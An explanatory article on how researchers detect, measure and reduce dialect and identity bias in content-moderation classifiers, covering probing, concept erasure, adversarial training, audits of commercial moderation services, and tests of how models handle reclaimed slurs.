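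### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs thousands of posts through a trained model, leaving its weights unchanged, and records the model's representation of each post. The researcher labels each post with its author's group, usually with a group estimator, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the group from the representation. The researcher then tests the probe on new posts and compares its accuracy with that of guessing.

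Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found group information in models trained for tasks that have little to do with it. They used 166,000 tweets from the collection behind the Blodgett estimator, half in AAE and half in white-aligned English. One model learned to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or unhappy emojis, and another whether it had mentioned another user. Probes recovered the dialect label 64.5% of the time from the first model and 71.5% from the second, compared with 50% for guessing. When one group wrote most of the tweets in one class, the figures rose to 73.5% and 73.8%. Neither task is moderation, but toxicity datasets have this kind of imbalance.

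Elazar and Goldberg call the attribute "race", but they note that their labels correlate closely with the language of the tweets. The probes therefore show that the models retained information about dialect, but they don't establish that the models identified Black authors.

Some probes learn only patterns specific to the collection they were trained on. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, tested a probe that predicted authors' age from the mention-prediction model. The probe was right 67.9% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection, but only 50% to 51% of the time on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. The probes for gender also did little better than chance on new collections. Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the test for race.

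### Information that the decision ignores

Suppose a model represents each post with two numbers, one for how heated it is and one for its dialect. It calculates

score = heat + w × dialect

and removes posts that score above 0.8.

| Post | Heat | Dialect | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE greeting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| White-aligned greeting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
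| Heated AAE comment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Heated white-aligned comment | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A probe that labels a post "AAE" whenever its dialect number is above 0.5 classifies every post correctly. If the weight w is 0, the dialect number doesn't affect the model's decisions. If w is 0.3, the model removes the heated AAE comment but leaves up its white-aligned equivalent. The probe is equally accurate in both cases because the two models differ only in w, which is applied after the representation.

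Probes can also read information from real models that the models' predictions don't depend on. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied the language model BERT. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six grammatical properties, they found no significant relationship between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

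A probe that fails is more informative. Suppose two groups write equal numbers of posts, and someone guesses that group A wrote every removed post and group B wrote the rest. The chance of being right is

½ × P(removed | A) + ½ × P(not removed | B) = ½ + ½ × (difference in removal rates)

The model calculates its decision from the representation, so the best possible probe must predict the group at least as accurately as the decision does. If that probe is right 56% of the time, the removal rates can differ by at most 12 points. If it is right 100% of the time, the difference could be anything from 0 to 100 points. However, nobody can be sure they have found the best possible probe.

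### Testing whether the information matters

One way to test influence is to estimate how much each word contributes to the score. In occlusion, a researcher hides a word, scores the text again and counts the change as the word's contribution. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, shows such contributions in colour, with red for words that pushed the score strongly towards a hate speech decision and blue for words that pushed it the other way.

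These contributions can mislead when the effect of one feature depends on another. In the earlier example of two signals that mattered only in combination, a post with both AAE grammar and a slang word scored 0.60. Removing the slang lowered the score by 0.29, and standardising the grammar instead lowered it by 0.28. These contributions add up to 0.57, but making both changes lowered the score by only 0.30. Contributions can also be too small. If a post contains two swearwords and either is enough for a high score, hiding one barely changes the score, so both seem unimportant.

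Attribution also identifies individual words, so it can't show on its own whether a model is responding to dialect. If "ass" accounts for most of a post's score, the model may be reacting to the word the same way whoever uses it. To find an effect of dialect, a researcher would have to compare the word's contribution in AAE sentences with its contribution in similar white-aligned ones.

Erasure tests the dialect information more directly. The researcher trains a probe, finds the direction in the representation that it relies on, removes that direction and runs the rest of the model on what remains. If h is the representation and p is the probe's direction, then

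erased h = h − [(p · h) / (p · p)] × p

In the two-number model, p is (0, 1), so erasure sets the dialect number to 0. The heated AAE comment then scores 0.60 for any value of w. That score is unchanged if w was 0, but if w was 0.3, it has fallen from 0.87 and the comment stays up.

Removing anything from a representation can damage it, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, which should do less harm if the erased information matters. They also gave back the erased property to the model as an explicit label and retrained its later layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

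The first control exposed a serious weakness in the erasure method they used, iterative nullspace projection, which trains one probe after another and removes the directions each one uses. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with this method and two more precise ones. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's average representation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, originally 94.1%, after each method removed detailed part-of-speech information.

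| Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasure | After as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

The iterative method seems to have the largest effect, but random removal did even more damage. Only the other two methods provide good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

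Even these controls can miss a mistake that matters for moderation. Suppose the AAE posts used to train the probe were more heated than the others, as they might be in the Davidson dataset. The probe could then use heat as a clue to dialect and learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Erasing that direction from a white-aligned threat with a heat of 0.95 and a dialect number of 0.1 leaves (0.56, −0.42). A model with w = 0 would now miss the threat, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using dialect. Restoring the dialect as a label wouldn't reveal the error, because retrained layers could combine the label with the remaining numbers to calculate the heat. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can compensate for unrelated damage in this way. Training the probe on posts that are equally heated in both dialects avoids the problem.

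A researcher can also swap the dialect information between posts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Giulianelli et al., 2026) describes how to copy the part of the representation that a probe relies on from one text into another, a form of activation patching. Unlike erasure, which tests what happens without the information, patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. If w is 0.3, giving the heated white-aligned comment the AAE comment's dialect number raises its score from 0.63 to 0.87.

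Repeating the swap with random posts gives the influence measure in Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use. If the four kinds of post in the table are equally common, a random swap changes 25% of decisions when w is 0.3 and none when w is 0. In both cases, the dialect number is perfectly associated with the group.

Their measure of association also requires the group to predict the component. This rules out a post's entire representation, which may reveal dialect but isn't determined by it. Without this requirement, almost any text classifier would count as using a proxy, because its full input usually reveals something about the author.

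### Training against an adversary

Developers usually want to remove the dependence as well as measure it. In adversarial training, an encoder produces the representation, a classifier predicts the label from it, and an adversary tries to predict the protected attribute from the same numbers. Elazar and Goldberg trained the parts with two objectives:

adversary: minimise L(guess, dialect)

encoder and classifier: minimise L(prediction, label) − λ × L(guess, dialect)

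L is cross-entropy, and λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the adversary. A gradient-reversal layer implements this by passing the representation to the adversary unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder.

In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy settled around chance and stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary. The probe reached 56.0% accuracy on the same tweets and 59.7% on 166,000 new ones. In the mention task, a new probe reached 63.1%. The encoder had changed in ways that lowered one adversary's accuracy, but training a new classifier still recovered group information that the adversary had not detected.

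Stronger adversaries helped somewhat, but not consistently. Using five adversaries reduced the fresh probe's accuracy in the emoji task to 54.8%, but raising λ to 5 reduced emoji prediction itself to chance. Probes still consistently recognised some tweets, including "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". These tended to contain rarer words than the tweets probes could not classify, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to adjust them.

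Xia and colleagues applied a modified version to hate speech. They first trained the encoder and classifier normally, to minimise L(score, toxicity label). They then alternated between two steps:

adversary: minimise L(guess, dialect)

encoder and classifier: minimise α × L(score, toxicity label) + (1 − α) × L(guess, 0.5)

They set α to 0.05, which gives the dialect term 19 times the weight of the toxicity term. The target of 0.5 improves on Elazar and Goldberg's objective because it rewards the encoder for making the adversary unsure rather than confidently wrong. An adversary that is wrong about every tweet reveals the dialect as fully as one that is always right, since anyone could reverse its answers.

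The table shows false positive rates for AAE tweets before and after the second stage. The 20,000 extra tweets have no toxicity labels, so Xia and colleagues assumed they were all harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets | Wrongly called abusive or offensive | Wrongly called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta, AAE | 20.9% → 17.7% | 3.2% → 2.6% |
| Founta | 20,000 extra AAE tweets | 16.4% → 14.3% | 5.0% → 4.5% |
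| Davidson | Davidson, AAE | 38.3% → 42.6% | 0.7% → 2.1% |
| Davidson | 20,000 extra AAE tweets | 23.7% → 24.3% | 0.3% → 0.8% |

On the Founta dataset, the method reduced every rate but lowered overall accuracy by about one point. The drop from 16.4% to 14.3% means about 430 fewer flagged tweets, which is too many to be due to sampling chance.

With the Davidson dataset, the rates rose. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which has only 49 acceptable AAE tweets. If they calculated the rate from those 49, the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. Small differences between training runs can easily cause a change of that size. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, trained a BERT classifier ten times on the Davidson dataset and tested it on about 13 acceptable AAE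 tweets. Its false positive rate had a standard deviation of 11.5 points across the ten runs.

The method also failed to help on the 20,000 extra tweets, which the small test set can't explain. The training labels probably contributed. When a model can't use dialect, its predicted probability that an unclear tweet is toxic moves towards the share of toxic labels in the whole dataset. About 32% of tweets in the Founta dataset are labelled toxic, so the probability for an AAE tweet falls a lot. In the Davidson dataset the share is about 83%, so the model still predicts "offensive".

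The adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by only 2 to 10 points during this training. When Xia and colleagues trained for longer, hate speech accuracy dropped sharply, and they concluded that they couldn't remove the dialect information completely without harming the classifier.

### The same methods in a larger model

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020; posted online in 2025) tested both forms of adversarial training on RoBERTa, using the Founta dataset. Accuracy at recognising dialect fell from 83% to mostly below 35%, but the gap in errors between AAE and white-aligned tweets hardly changed. Before the training, the model wrongly labelled 8.9% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. Afterwards, the figures were 8.7% and 3.8% with Xia and colleagues' method and 8.9% and 4.4% with gradient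 reversal.

The drop in dialect accuracy is hard to interpret. The overall results imply that about 18% of the test tweets were in AAE. If Iftimie and Zinn measured dialect accuracy on the same tweets, an adversary with no dialect information would score 82% by always predicting "white-aligned" and 18% by always predicting "AAE". Testing a newly trained probe on equal numbers of tweets in each dialect would have settled whether the model still contained dialect information.

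Iftimie and Zinn then discarded white-aligned training tweets until both dialects had the same mix of labels. With this data, both adversarial training methods reduced the share of AAE tweets wrongly called abusive from 10.7% to 8.6%. But the share wrongly called hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with Xia and colleagues' method and to 3.4% with gradient reversal, so a platform that removes both abusive and hateful posts would have gained little. Errors on white-aligned tweets also increased, which means the gap between the dialects narrowed partly because white-aligned tweets were treated worse. In a simpler version with a single toxic category, Iftimie and Zinn found no comparable improvement.

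### More thorough erasure

Linear methods such as LEACE can leave group information that a nonlinear probe can recover. Suppose half of the AAE posts have a dialect number of 0.1 and half have 0.9, while every white-aligned post has 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so a standard linear probe learns nothing, but a probe that measures the distance from 0.5 identifies the group every time.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that suitable nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover attributes after earlier erasure methods, including adversarial ones. Their own method gradually removes nonlinear dependence on the attribute, and they measure how much accuracy on the main task is lost in the process. The loss was smaller for more capable language models, whose representations separated the attribute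 more cleanly from the rest of the content.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduce that cost further. Their encoder produces a representation z that should be independent of the attribute, while a decoder must rebuild the original representation from z and the attribute together. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and the attribute

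If the reconstruction is perfect and independence is complete, z provably keeps everything except the attribute. In a test on short biographies, a probe recovered gender only about 56% of the time, close to chance, while a classifier still predicted the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was at most 61%. Simai and colleagues also tested AAE and white-aligned tweets, but they used the emoji and mention tasks, so they did not measure wrongful removals.

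The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the content worth keeping. In content moderation, this assumption is false if casual swearing is more common in one dialect. Completely erasing dialect would then also remove some information about swearing. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that small violations did little harm, but they warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

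*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) takes the opposite approach and strengthens the AAE signal in six openly available language models. The researchers averaged the difference between each model's internal activations for AAE tweets and for their standard English translations, which gave a dialect direction. To find where to apply it, they added noise to the AAE words in a text and restored the original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers whose restoration did most to make the model prefer an AAE continuation. Whenever the model ran, they added the direction at those layers:

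new activation = old activation + β × layer weight × dialect direction

Here too, the tasks were labelling sentiment and continuing a text, not moderation. Among tweets whose sentiment label stayed the same after retranslation into AAE, 13% to 48% got different labels in the two dialects before steering. Steering raised agreement between the AAE and standard versions by 4 to 14 points, but to no more than 86% in any model. This is evidence that the direction influences sentiment labels. A moderation model might respond differently, and even if its decisions became more consistent, that could mean either fewer wrongful removals of AAE posts or more wrongful removals of standard ones.

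### What removal shows about the original model

If adversarial training lowers the false positive rate for AAE, that doesn't prove the original model was using dialect. The training changes the whole encoder, and the new model may flag fewer tweets overall. Xia and colleagues' results tables give false positive rates only for AAE tweets, so they don't show whether the rate for white-aligned tweets fell too. Repeating the training with randomly shuffled dialect labels would be a useful control. If the AAE rate fell just as much, removing dialect information would not be the reason.

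Elazar and colleagues decided against adversarial training because they wanted to explain the behaviour of an existing model, and retraining would have replaced it. Erasing dialect information from a frozen moderation classifier would avoid this problem. Xia and colleagues, Iftimie and Zinn, and Halevy and colleagues all trained new models, so their results are better evidence about possible remedies than about how the original classifiers reached their decisions.

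If a gap remains after the dialect information is removed, the original model may still have relied on dialect. Some of that information may have survived in a form the probe couldn't detect. The bias may also have entered the model's measure of offensiveness. Suppose raters so often marked heated AAE comments as abusive that the two-number model learned to give them a heat of 0.85 instead of 0.6. Setting the dialect number to 0 would not stop the model from removing those comments. Correcting the labels, as Zhou and colleagues tried to do, addresses this source of bias directly.

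### Using dialect to choose a classifier

Halevy and colleagues built a system that uses dialect explicitly. A general BERT classifier first judges each tweet. If it flags the tweet, the Blodgett estimator calculates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. If that probability is at least 0.6, a specialised classifier makes the final decision. They built this second classifier by further pretraining BERT on unlabelled AAE tweets and then training it on only the AAE tweets in the toxicity datasets.

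They tested the system on the Davidson and Founta datasets and on two combinations of several datasets, one for general toxicity and one for hate speech.

| Training data | AAE false positive rate: BERT alone / ensemble | Toxic or hateful AAE tweets missed: BERT alone / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% / 26.2% | 0.2% / 0.4% |
| Founta | 22.9% / 18.3% | 0.1% / 1.6% |
| Combined, toxic | 30.0% / 27.7% | 0.8% / 1.6% |
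| Combined, hateful | 3.5% / 0.8% | 52.4% / 79.5% |

Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, but the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The Davidson and Founta test sets contained only about 13 and 17 acceptable AAE tweets, so each fall amounts to less than one tweet on average. The specialised classifier also receives only tweets that the general one has flagged, so it can only remove flags. Even if it decided at random, it would wrongly flag fewer AAE tweets and miss more abusive ones. On the combined toxicity data, the system still flagged AAE tweets 2.8 times as often as white-aligned ones.

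A drawback is that the system missed about four in five hateful AAE tweets, up from about half. Halevy and colleagues argue that some of these apparent misses correct biased labels. They examined all 17 misclassified AAE tweets from one run and disagreed with the original label on six, including a harmless tweet about eating cottage cheese.

They also tested ways of correcting a single classifier. One used the occlusion method described above to penalise BERT for relying too heavily on particular words. The simpler version of this lowered the AAE false positive rate on the Founta dataset from 22.9% to 20.6%, but raised it on the combined toxicity data from 30.0% to 39.2%.

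The ensemble estimates dialect from the text alone, so two people who post the same sentence get the same decision, which is an advantage over giving the model each user's race. But its dialect estimator makes mistakes. Three of the 17 errors were toxic tweets that the estimator had wrongly classed as AAE. Two of these tweets attacked Black people, one apparently in a mocking imitation of the dialect, and the specialised classifier overturned the general classifier's correct flags. Using the specialised classifier only when the AAE estimate reached 0.8 would have kept those two flags, but tweets with weaker signs of AAE would no longer get a second judgement.

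## Testing commercial and language-model moderators from outside

Reading or erasing a model's internal information about dialect requires a copy of the model. Companies that sell moderation rarely provide one, so an outside auditor usually has to send texts to the service and study the scores it returns.

An auditor can still learn a lot from how a moderator scores well-chosen texts. Labelled posts give its error rates, rewriting a post to change the dialect or identity shows whether that changes the score, and hiding one word at a time shows which words raise it. These tests suit the causal definition of proxy discrimination, but they can't establish proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it, because that requires access to the model's workings. They also can't show whether a skew came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of training texts.

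The auditor must also choose a threshold, because most services return a score and leave the decision to the customer. Suppose a service scores two versions of a post at 0.62 and 0.48. A site that removes posts above 0.5 would remove only the first, while a site that uses 0.4 would remove both and a site that uses 0.7 would remove neither. An error rate measured at one threshold therefore applies only to customers who use that threshold.

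### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* reports a 2024 audit of Perspective and of services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The audit used about five million queries and four datasets, each split evenly between hateful or toxic texts and acceptable ones. The table gives results for two of the datasets, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. The abuse in Civil Comments is mostly explicit, while ToxiGen consists of machine-written sentences about minority groups in which any hostility is usually implied.

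| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged / violations missed | ToxiGen: acceptable texts flagged / violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

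OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a misprint. The reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful sentences.

Perspective's 75.4% is partly due to the threshold. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a hateful sentence scored higher than a harmless one 83% of the time, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. Google's AUC was only 0.65, and changing the threshold would not improve it. Customers got little help choosing a threshold. Perspective came with some advice, but Google told users in its documentation not to "depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

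Even the better results would look worse on a real site. If 5% of comments broke the rules, about 61% of Amazon's flags would be wrong at its Civil Comments error rates. The audit also kept only comments on which all raters agreed, so it left out the hardest cases. Perspective's AUC varied by dataset, from 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published, to between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three.

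Some errors were especially common in text about particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. To test whether identity words caused such errors, the team swapped a majority term for a minority one in about 35,000 sentence pairs. Minority terms usually raised the score, and LGBTQIA+ terms did so in every service and sample. The average rise was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the smallest effects overall.

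The team also used SHAP, a refinement of occlusion that hides words in many combinations, to see which words contributed to mistakes. "Gay" and "jews" were among the words that most raised the scores of harmless texts that were wrongly flagged, while "lucky" and "health" helped keep the scores of hateful texts below the threshold. The analysis covered only misclassified texts, so it doesn't show how often the same words contributed to correct decisions.

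For *Lost in Moderation*, two researchers classified a sample of 928 false positives by hand. Neutral sentences with an identity word made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of each service's sample. Reclaimed slurs accounted for at most 10% and dialect for at most 7%. These shares depend on what the datasets contain, so the low figure for dialect doesn't mean the services handle dialect well. The study provides evidence mainly about the groups that a text mentions, and much less about the people who write it.

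### What relying on Perspective cost researchers

The team ran the error-rate and word-swap tests in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. Perspective's history shows why such repetition is necessary. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test whether language models continue them abusively, after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without announcing it clearly. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on HELM, a widely used benchmark.

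An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that GPT-3's score on a standard measure of toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.62 only because the version of Perspective had changed. Anyone who compared a newer model's score from the updated version with GPT-3's published score would have credited the newer model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective.

An audit of bias has the same problem. If the gap between AAE and white-aligned posts falls from 12 points to 8, the vendor may have corrected a bias or simply lowered all its scores. An auditor can tell which happened by rescoring the same texts on each date and checking whether the scores of acceptable AAE posts have changed relative to the rest. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to record the date, the threshold and, where possible, the version. Many papers turned Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels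 at thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting them. Few researchers can have known that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, since the published documentation omitted this.

Dependence on one tool also hid some errors. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 83 evaluated Perspective, and the other 140 used it to measure online discussion, filter training text or grade language models. Some researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's labels and then tested them against Perspective, so the tests could not reveal mistakes the classifiers had copied from it.

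Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outside researchers could measure Perspective's disparities but couldn't determine whether it scored African American English too high because of the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw. The public definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the available instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

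Hartmann and colleagues caution that the amount of criticism Perspective has received doesn't mean it is worse than its competitors, and they think some of its successors repeat its problems. Perspective's faults were easier to find because Jigsaw published model descriptions, data and evaluations of bias. OpenAI offers its free moderation service under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name can change. Models that anyone can download, such as Google's ShieldGemma, stay fixed, but they take a written policy as part of their input. Their results therefore depend on the policy as well as the model, and developers seldom keep track of policy versions.

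### How communities read reclaimed slurs

In tests with the HateCheck suite in 2021, four models, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) notes that the same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, and suggests that models see plenty of friendly swearing in training but few friendly slurs.

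Thiago Dias Oliva and others found in 2021 that Perspective scored the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. They attributed this to "mock impoliteness", in which members of a community trade insults to cope with real hostility.

Rebecca Dorn and others examined gender-queer speech in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), Dorn's study found that models disproportionately flag slurs that LGBTQIA+ people use in a reclaimed sense, and that labels from community members did not solve the problem.

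Chance and colleagues extended this work to three communities. They selected 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word ("b\*tch"). Twenty-one people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities rated them, with at least five raters per post. The raters came through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they knew more about the technology than most users.

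The raters assumed that a post's author belonged to the community when they judged whether a slur was reclaimed. They also decided whether a moderation model should report the post, first if the author was a member and then if the author was an outsider. Chance and colleagues measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They then compared the share of raters who would report each post with Perspective's "identity attack" score.

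| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the slur is reclaimed | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Agreement on whether the slur is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Average gap between raters and Perspective if the author is a member | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Average gap between raters and Perspective if the author is an outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Raters from the same community disagreed widely, partly because some lacked context. Two people read a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one connected it with Beyoncé. Personal history also contributed to the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they regarded it as belonging mainly to gay men who aren't trans.

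For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the raters' when the raters imagined an outsider as the author. Perspective gave every such post a score of at least 0.40, and consistently high scores match how people judge the word when an outsider uses it, so the closer match doesn't mean that Perspective inferred the author's race. Perspective made a plainer error with the f-word when it gave a high score to "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity", in which the word is British slang for cigarettes.

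### Eight systems on the same 300 posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used these posts to test possible replacements for Perspective. The candidates were four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI) and four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, and WildLlama). Each of the eight had to label a slur as reclaimed or derogatory, and the correct answer was the raters' majority vote.

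They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose raters call 59 of 100 posts reclaimed and a system calls 60 reclaimed. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on about 52 posts. If the system and the raters agree on 60 of the 100 posts, kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17. A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

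Across the three slurs together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best reached only 0.04. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose models. About 59% of the posts were judged reclaimed by majority vote, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only when the prompt included definitions.

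The n-word result is weaker evidence against the systems than it appears, because the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether the n-word was reclaimed. No system can reliably match a majority vote that is close to random. The systems may well handle the n-word worst, but these labels can't show that.

WildGuard's failure doesn't depend on the raters, because it flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not tweets. All 300 posts contained a slur, so the experiment also can't show whether WildGuard would have flagged similar posts without one.

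### Adding a sentence to the policy

ShieldGemma's standard policy on hate speech prohibits racial slurs and does not mention reclaimed ones. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit.

Most of this improvement seems to have come from flagging less. The new sentence lowered the estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the probability fell almost equally for reclaimed (0.15) and derogatory (0.13) posts. For the b-word, it fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The overall difference must therefore come from the f-word or from the different mix of slurs among reclaimed and derogatory posts.

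A simple comparison shows how little the higher F1 proves. A system that never flagged anything would find all the reclaimed posts, and 59% of its "reclaimed" labels would be right. F1 combines these two shares:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) = 0.74

That is higher than ShieldGemma's score with the improved policy, but such a system would leave every attack online. A platform that tests a new policy sentence only on harmless posts could easily mistake a less sensitive model for a more accurate one.

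For the models that could write explanations, Chance and Chang instead added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The explanations then repeated words from the definitions, whichever label the model gave. For example, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Without the definitions, the explanations had mentioned women and LGBTQ people by name for slurs against those groups, but only "communities" for the n-word.

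Besides adding definitions, the longer prompt told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the raters had done. The shorter prompt left this open. Some of the improvement may have come from this assumption, and testing a prompt that included it without the definitions would have shown how much.

Chance and Chang describe LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard as systems that a prompt can't steer, and did not try to edit their policies. But Hartmann and colleagues count Llama Guard among the models that take a policy from the prompt. If they are right, Llama Guard's failures on reclaimed slurs may be easier to test and correct than the audit suggests.

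The audit has other limits. With only 100 posts per slur, its figures are imprecise. Chance and colleagues used the classifier Detoxify to select posts with very high or very low scores before any human saw them, so ordinary borderline posts are probably under-represented. The systems also performed different tasks. GPT-4o classified slurs as reclaimed or not, while LlamaGuard 3 classified texts as safe or unsafe, and Chance and Chang treated "unsafe" as "derogatory". If a post used a slur in a friendly way but also threatened someone, a model that correctly flagged the threat would be marked wrong.

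Finally, GPT-4o and the downloadable models date from 2024 or earlier, and the audit didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard or any other recent reasoning model. Newer models may do better, especially when given the surrounding conversation, but the audit gives no reason to assume that a more detailed policy will be enough.

### Reacting to a word or to its author

A model may over-flag reclaimed slurs because it reacts to the word itself, whoever seems to have written it, or because it infers the author's group from the rest of the post and scores some groups more harshly. The audits of reclaimed slurs mostly support the first explanation. WildGuard flagged everything, Perspective never gave the n-word a low score, and LlamaGuard 3 assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to largely the same categories of harm.

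None of these audits kept the slur and the message fixed while changing the dialect around them, a test that could separate the explanations. If the score stayed the same, the slur would explain it. If AAE grammar raised the score, the model would be penalising the dialect as well. If AAE grammar lowered the score, the model would be treating the dialect as a sign of friendly use, which could protect Black users but would also let some outsiders avoid moderation by imitating the dialect.

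A model that reacts only to a word can still be using a proxy. If the people who use a slur in a friendly way are mostly Black, a model that flags the word will wrongly remove more of Black users' posts without inferring anything about the users. Erasing dialect from the model's representation would not fix this, because the model needs more information about how people are using the word.

### Pictures of bodies

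In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers for "not safe for work" images on artistic nudes and found a gender bias and a bias related to artistic style. The classifiers had particular difficulty when they relied on the image alone, and an approach that combined images with text worked better.

As with a ban on swearing, a gender bias in such a system may come from the site's rule rather than the model. A classifier that scores women's bare chests higher than men's is applying the rule if the site bans only women's, but if the site bans only sexual images, it will wrongly remove more paintings of women than of men. In both cases, the bias depends on the gender of the person in the picture, who may have no connection with the museum or artist whose post the site removes.

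### Languages that the models know poorly

Some groups are at a disadvantage because a moderator processes their language poorly. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. The language model Grok 3 generated country-specific scenarios, such as local political disputes, and wrote two safe and two unsafe chatbot requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the requests. Software then translated the requests from English, and reviewers corrected the translations, producing about 2,000 requests per language with matching English versions.

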